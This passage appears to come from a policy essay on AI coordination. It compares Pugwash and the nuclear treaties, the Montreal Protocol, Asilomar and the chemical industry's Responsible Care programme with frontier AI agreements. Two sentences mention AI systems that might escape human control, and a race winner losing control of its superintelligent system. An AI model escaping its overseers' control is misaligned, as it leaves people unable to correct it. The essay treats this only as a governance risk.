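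Governments have sometimes avoided the lowest-common-denominator problem by going ahead without reluctant countries. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by vetoes in UN weapons talks began separate negotiations on cluster munitions, with a deadline and the option of voting. Wan and colleagues count 111 states that signed the resulting ban. The United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used the weapons. An AI treaty made this way might have strong terms but omit the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based.

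### Four precedents and AI

Four well-documented cases show more about how meetings work than an average across many cases can. Pugwash was a series of private scientists' conferences that may have influenced two nuclear treaties. The Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Asilomar conference set terms for early genetic engineering, and Responsible Care is the American chemical industry's voluntary safety programme. Because researchers tend to study famous cases, these four can't show how often meetings succeed.

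| Case | Main parties | Ease of checking | Commercial prize | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and the nuclear treaties | Two superpowers, plus Britain for the test ban | Easy for tests in the air and large missile radars | Small | Underground tests; more offensive missiles |
| Montreal Protocol | 24 countries at first; few large producers | Fairly easy, through air samples and trade records | Modest | Available within several years |
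| Asilomar | A small research field with one dominant funder | Fairly easy, because scientists publish their work | Mostly in the future | Safer experiments and weakened bacteria |
| Responsible Care | 130 to 160 companies | Possible for toxic emissions, hard for many other practices | Large | Cleaner processes, at varying cost |
| Frontier AI | Two leading states and perhaps a dozen or so developers | Hard | Very large | Weaker models, which don't win the race |

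### Pugwash and the test ban

When the Pugwash conferences began in 1957, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other opportunity to discuss nuclear weapons with each other. One of the conferences' main subjects was how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Each superpower could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake.

At a Pugwash conference in London in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations that would record tremors without letting foreign inspectors travel freely around the country. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the stations, so the treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Pugwash's clearest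 technical contribution therefore concerned underground tests, which the treaty still allowed.

Public anger probably did more to change the incentives. In 1954 fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2025) traces a worldwide movement against testing to this explosion and argues that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. Private diplomacy also helped. According to ZNetwork, the American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the speech that preceded the final negotiations.

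The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, and nearly all of the later tests were underground. Much of the public pressure for a complete ban faded as fallout declined, which is consistent with the concern that a modest agreement can take the place of a stronger one.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

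Pugwash has a better claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defence sites each, later reduced to one. American scientists had concluded that such defences could make both countries less safe.

One reason to limit missile defences was that they would fuel the arms race. Suppose a warhead costs $10 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $30 million. If one side spends $3 billion on stopping 100 warheads, the other can restore the threat by spending $1 billion on 100 more. The other reason was that defences would give each side more reason to strike first in a crisis, because they work better against the few missiles that survive a first strike than against a full attack.

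For Pugwash to have influenced Soviet policy, American scientists had to persuade Soviet scientists, the Soviet scientists had to persuade their leaders, and those leaders had to limit missile defences for that reason. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* examines each step, drawing mainly on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista.

Evidence for the first link is strong. In January 1964, the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year he was more sympathetic, according to two American scientists who had met him before and after further informal talks. Soviet scientists had access to the country's top leaders, but almost no record survives of what the scientists told them.

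The last link, from the scientists' argument to the Soviet leaders' decision, is the most doubtful. The leaders wanted an arms control success and may already have decided that missile defences would not work, in which case they gave up very little. Rani thinks they are about as likely to have decided this as to have still had hopes for the technology, which is Evangelista's view. If Evangelista is right, the scientists' argument was probably crucial.

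Adler (1992) argues in *The emergence of cooperation* that American experts did much to create the shared idea of nuclear arms control. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had to rely on theories about how one might begin. The experts supplied those theories, which spread abroad, but politicians chose which ones to use. Leaders face a similar problem with AI systems that might escape human control, because they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which theory is right.

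Historians have reason to be careful with participants' accounts. A Soviet memorandum from September 1972 credits Pugwash proposals with contributing to six agreements. The memorandum, reproduced in slides on the website of ICTP, a physics institute in Italy, comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov. He led the Soviet Pugwash group and had an interest in showing the Soviet Academy of Sciences that the meetings were worthwhile.

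In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write that Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. They note that informal diplomacy is hard to assess and that many relevant records remain classified. Critics have portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting tools of Soviet foreign policy. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the Nixon administration also wanted the ABM Treaty to give the United States an advantage, so a shared belief in stability can't fully explain the treaty.

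The treaty was also easier to make than an AI agreement would be, because it had only two parties, satellites could see the large radars that a national missile defence needed, and neither government was giving up a product with millions of customers. The Americans' argument was also strong because missile defences could harm the country that built them. Scientists would need to persuade governments of something similar about superintelligence, for example that the winner of the race would probably lose control of its own system.

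### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of the four cases. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 governments signed a general convention that required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

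Meetings helped governments agree on the evidence. In April 1987 the UN Environment Programme brought scientists to Würzburg in Germany to compare their computer models, whose forecasts differed. The scientists agreed that continued growth in CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which made it harder for any government to rely on whichever model suited it. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* recounts how 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol that September. They agreed to halve their use of CFCs, and later agreed to phase them out completely.

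The American payoffs already favoured restraint. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion over the long term. It put the benefits at more than $1 trillion even if no other country took part, mainly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Because the United States would gain by acting alone, it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements* notes that some researchers also call ozone a "benign" problem for the European Community, meaning that its members' interests were closely aligned.

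Substitutes reduced what industry had to give up. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could hope to sell the more expensive replacements. The protocol helped a leading company as well as the ozone layer, which shows that a rule can be good even when it benefits its supporters.

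For other countries, the protocol changed the payoffs through trade. Its members agreed to stop trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose converting its factories would cost a country 10, and losing the affected trade with every other country would cost it 25. If members account for 30% of that trade, staying out costs the country 7.5, which is less than converting. Once they account for more than 40%, staying out costs more than 10 and joining is cheaper.

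Payments lowered that threshold for poorer countries. In the example, a payment of 4 would reduce the cost of joining to 6, so the country would join once the members accounted for more than 24% of its trade. In 1990 governments created a fund to help poorer countries convert their industries, with an initial budget of $160 million over three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. Both did within two years. Poorer countries also got an extra decade to make the cuts.

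Cheating on the Montreal Protocol is hard to hide because CFCs escape into the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. *Lessons for COP30* reports that the protocol has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide.

The meetings deserve credit for the shared assessment, the trade rules and the fund, but conditions were unusually favourable. A frontier AI company can't switch to a harmless product that does the same job, and frontier models provide most of Anthropic's revenue, not 2%. An unauthorised training run also leaves no trace in the air. The trade rules are easier to copy, since countries that agreed on AI safety standards could refuse to buy models from, or sell chips to, anyone outside the agreement.

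### Why the pause before Asilomar held

Scientists have voluntarily paused research at least once. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some feared that a harmless laboratory microbe might acquire a gene for cancer or resistance to antibiotics and infect people. In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that July they published a letter asking researchers to suspend the most worrying experiments until an international conference could assess the danger.

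Researchers everywhere observed the pause produced by the small meeting at MIT, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although many had protested against it. About 150 scientists then met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, with lawyers and 16 journalists also present. They ended the pause by deciding, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules.

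In July 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that matched each kind of experiment to a level of physical protection, from ordinary laboratory practice to airlocks and showers. The guidelines also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the middle level of biological protection, only about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

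Scientists had a strong reason to comply with NIH rules because the agency funded the vast majority of this research in the United States and could withdraw its support. No such rule existed during the pause itself, but scientists still depended on the NIH for funding and on the good opinion of colleagues who reviewed their work. A secret experiment was also of limited use to academics, who get credit by publishing, whereas an AI company can profit from a model without explaining how it trained it.

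The pause was short and came before the largest commercial rewards. Genentech, the first major company in the field, opened in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with approved methods. The breach came when being first had become more valuable, though one breach doesn't show that the rules had failed.

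South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) argues that money and politics mattered even more than the meeting. That seems right for the years after 1976, when the NIH, as funder, could punish violations and politicians were threatening to legislate. Congress passed no law on the research, partly because the guidelines offered an alternative. In this case it worked fairly well, since experience soon suggested that the danger was small and the NIH relaxed its rules.

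Asilomar is still evidence against the strongest scepticism about meetings, because a few respected scientists persuaded many laboratories to stop work without the threat of a legal penalty. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a pause agreed by the companies' own researchers. But their employers pay for the work and also want to sell the result, while the NIH funded research without having a product to release before a rival did.

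### The chemical industry's promise

Responsible Care resembles the AI companies' promises more closely. The American chemical industry's trade association created it in 1989 after a series of accidents damaged public trust. The worst was a 1984 gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The association required every member to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, covering areas such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

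Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but had not done so when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox compared the programme's members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and members owned roughly a third of the facilities.

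The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and type of production. This let them compare a large pesticide factory with a small paint factory more fairly than they could using total emissions.

In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter test depended on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily have missed an effect. The study found no benefit from membership, but the results are too uncertain to conclude that the programme made its members worse.

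The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly 50% over the period. Non-members improved faster after Responsible Care began than before, while members continued at about their old pace. A report on members alone would have shown impressive progress but left out this comparison. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members, but other changes could also explain their faster improvement.

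Companies with higher emissions than similar firms were also more likely to be members, although members may have reported their emissions more accurately. King and Lenox warn that a shared label can become a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. The White House Accord carries a similar risk because Anthropic and SpaceX can both say they signed it, even though outside experts rated their safety practices very differently.

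By 2002 the trade association had strengthened the programme by adding a compulsory security scheme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King explains that effective schemes tend to combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. They also give members a forum for revising the rules, so meetings remain useful once outsiders can enforce the agreed rules.

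King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It had fewer companies to supervise than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between them, so a plant that closed for repairs was less likely to lose its customers to a rival. AI companies are also few, but they compete for the same customers, and no American regulator can yet order one to shut down a dangerous model.
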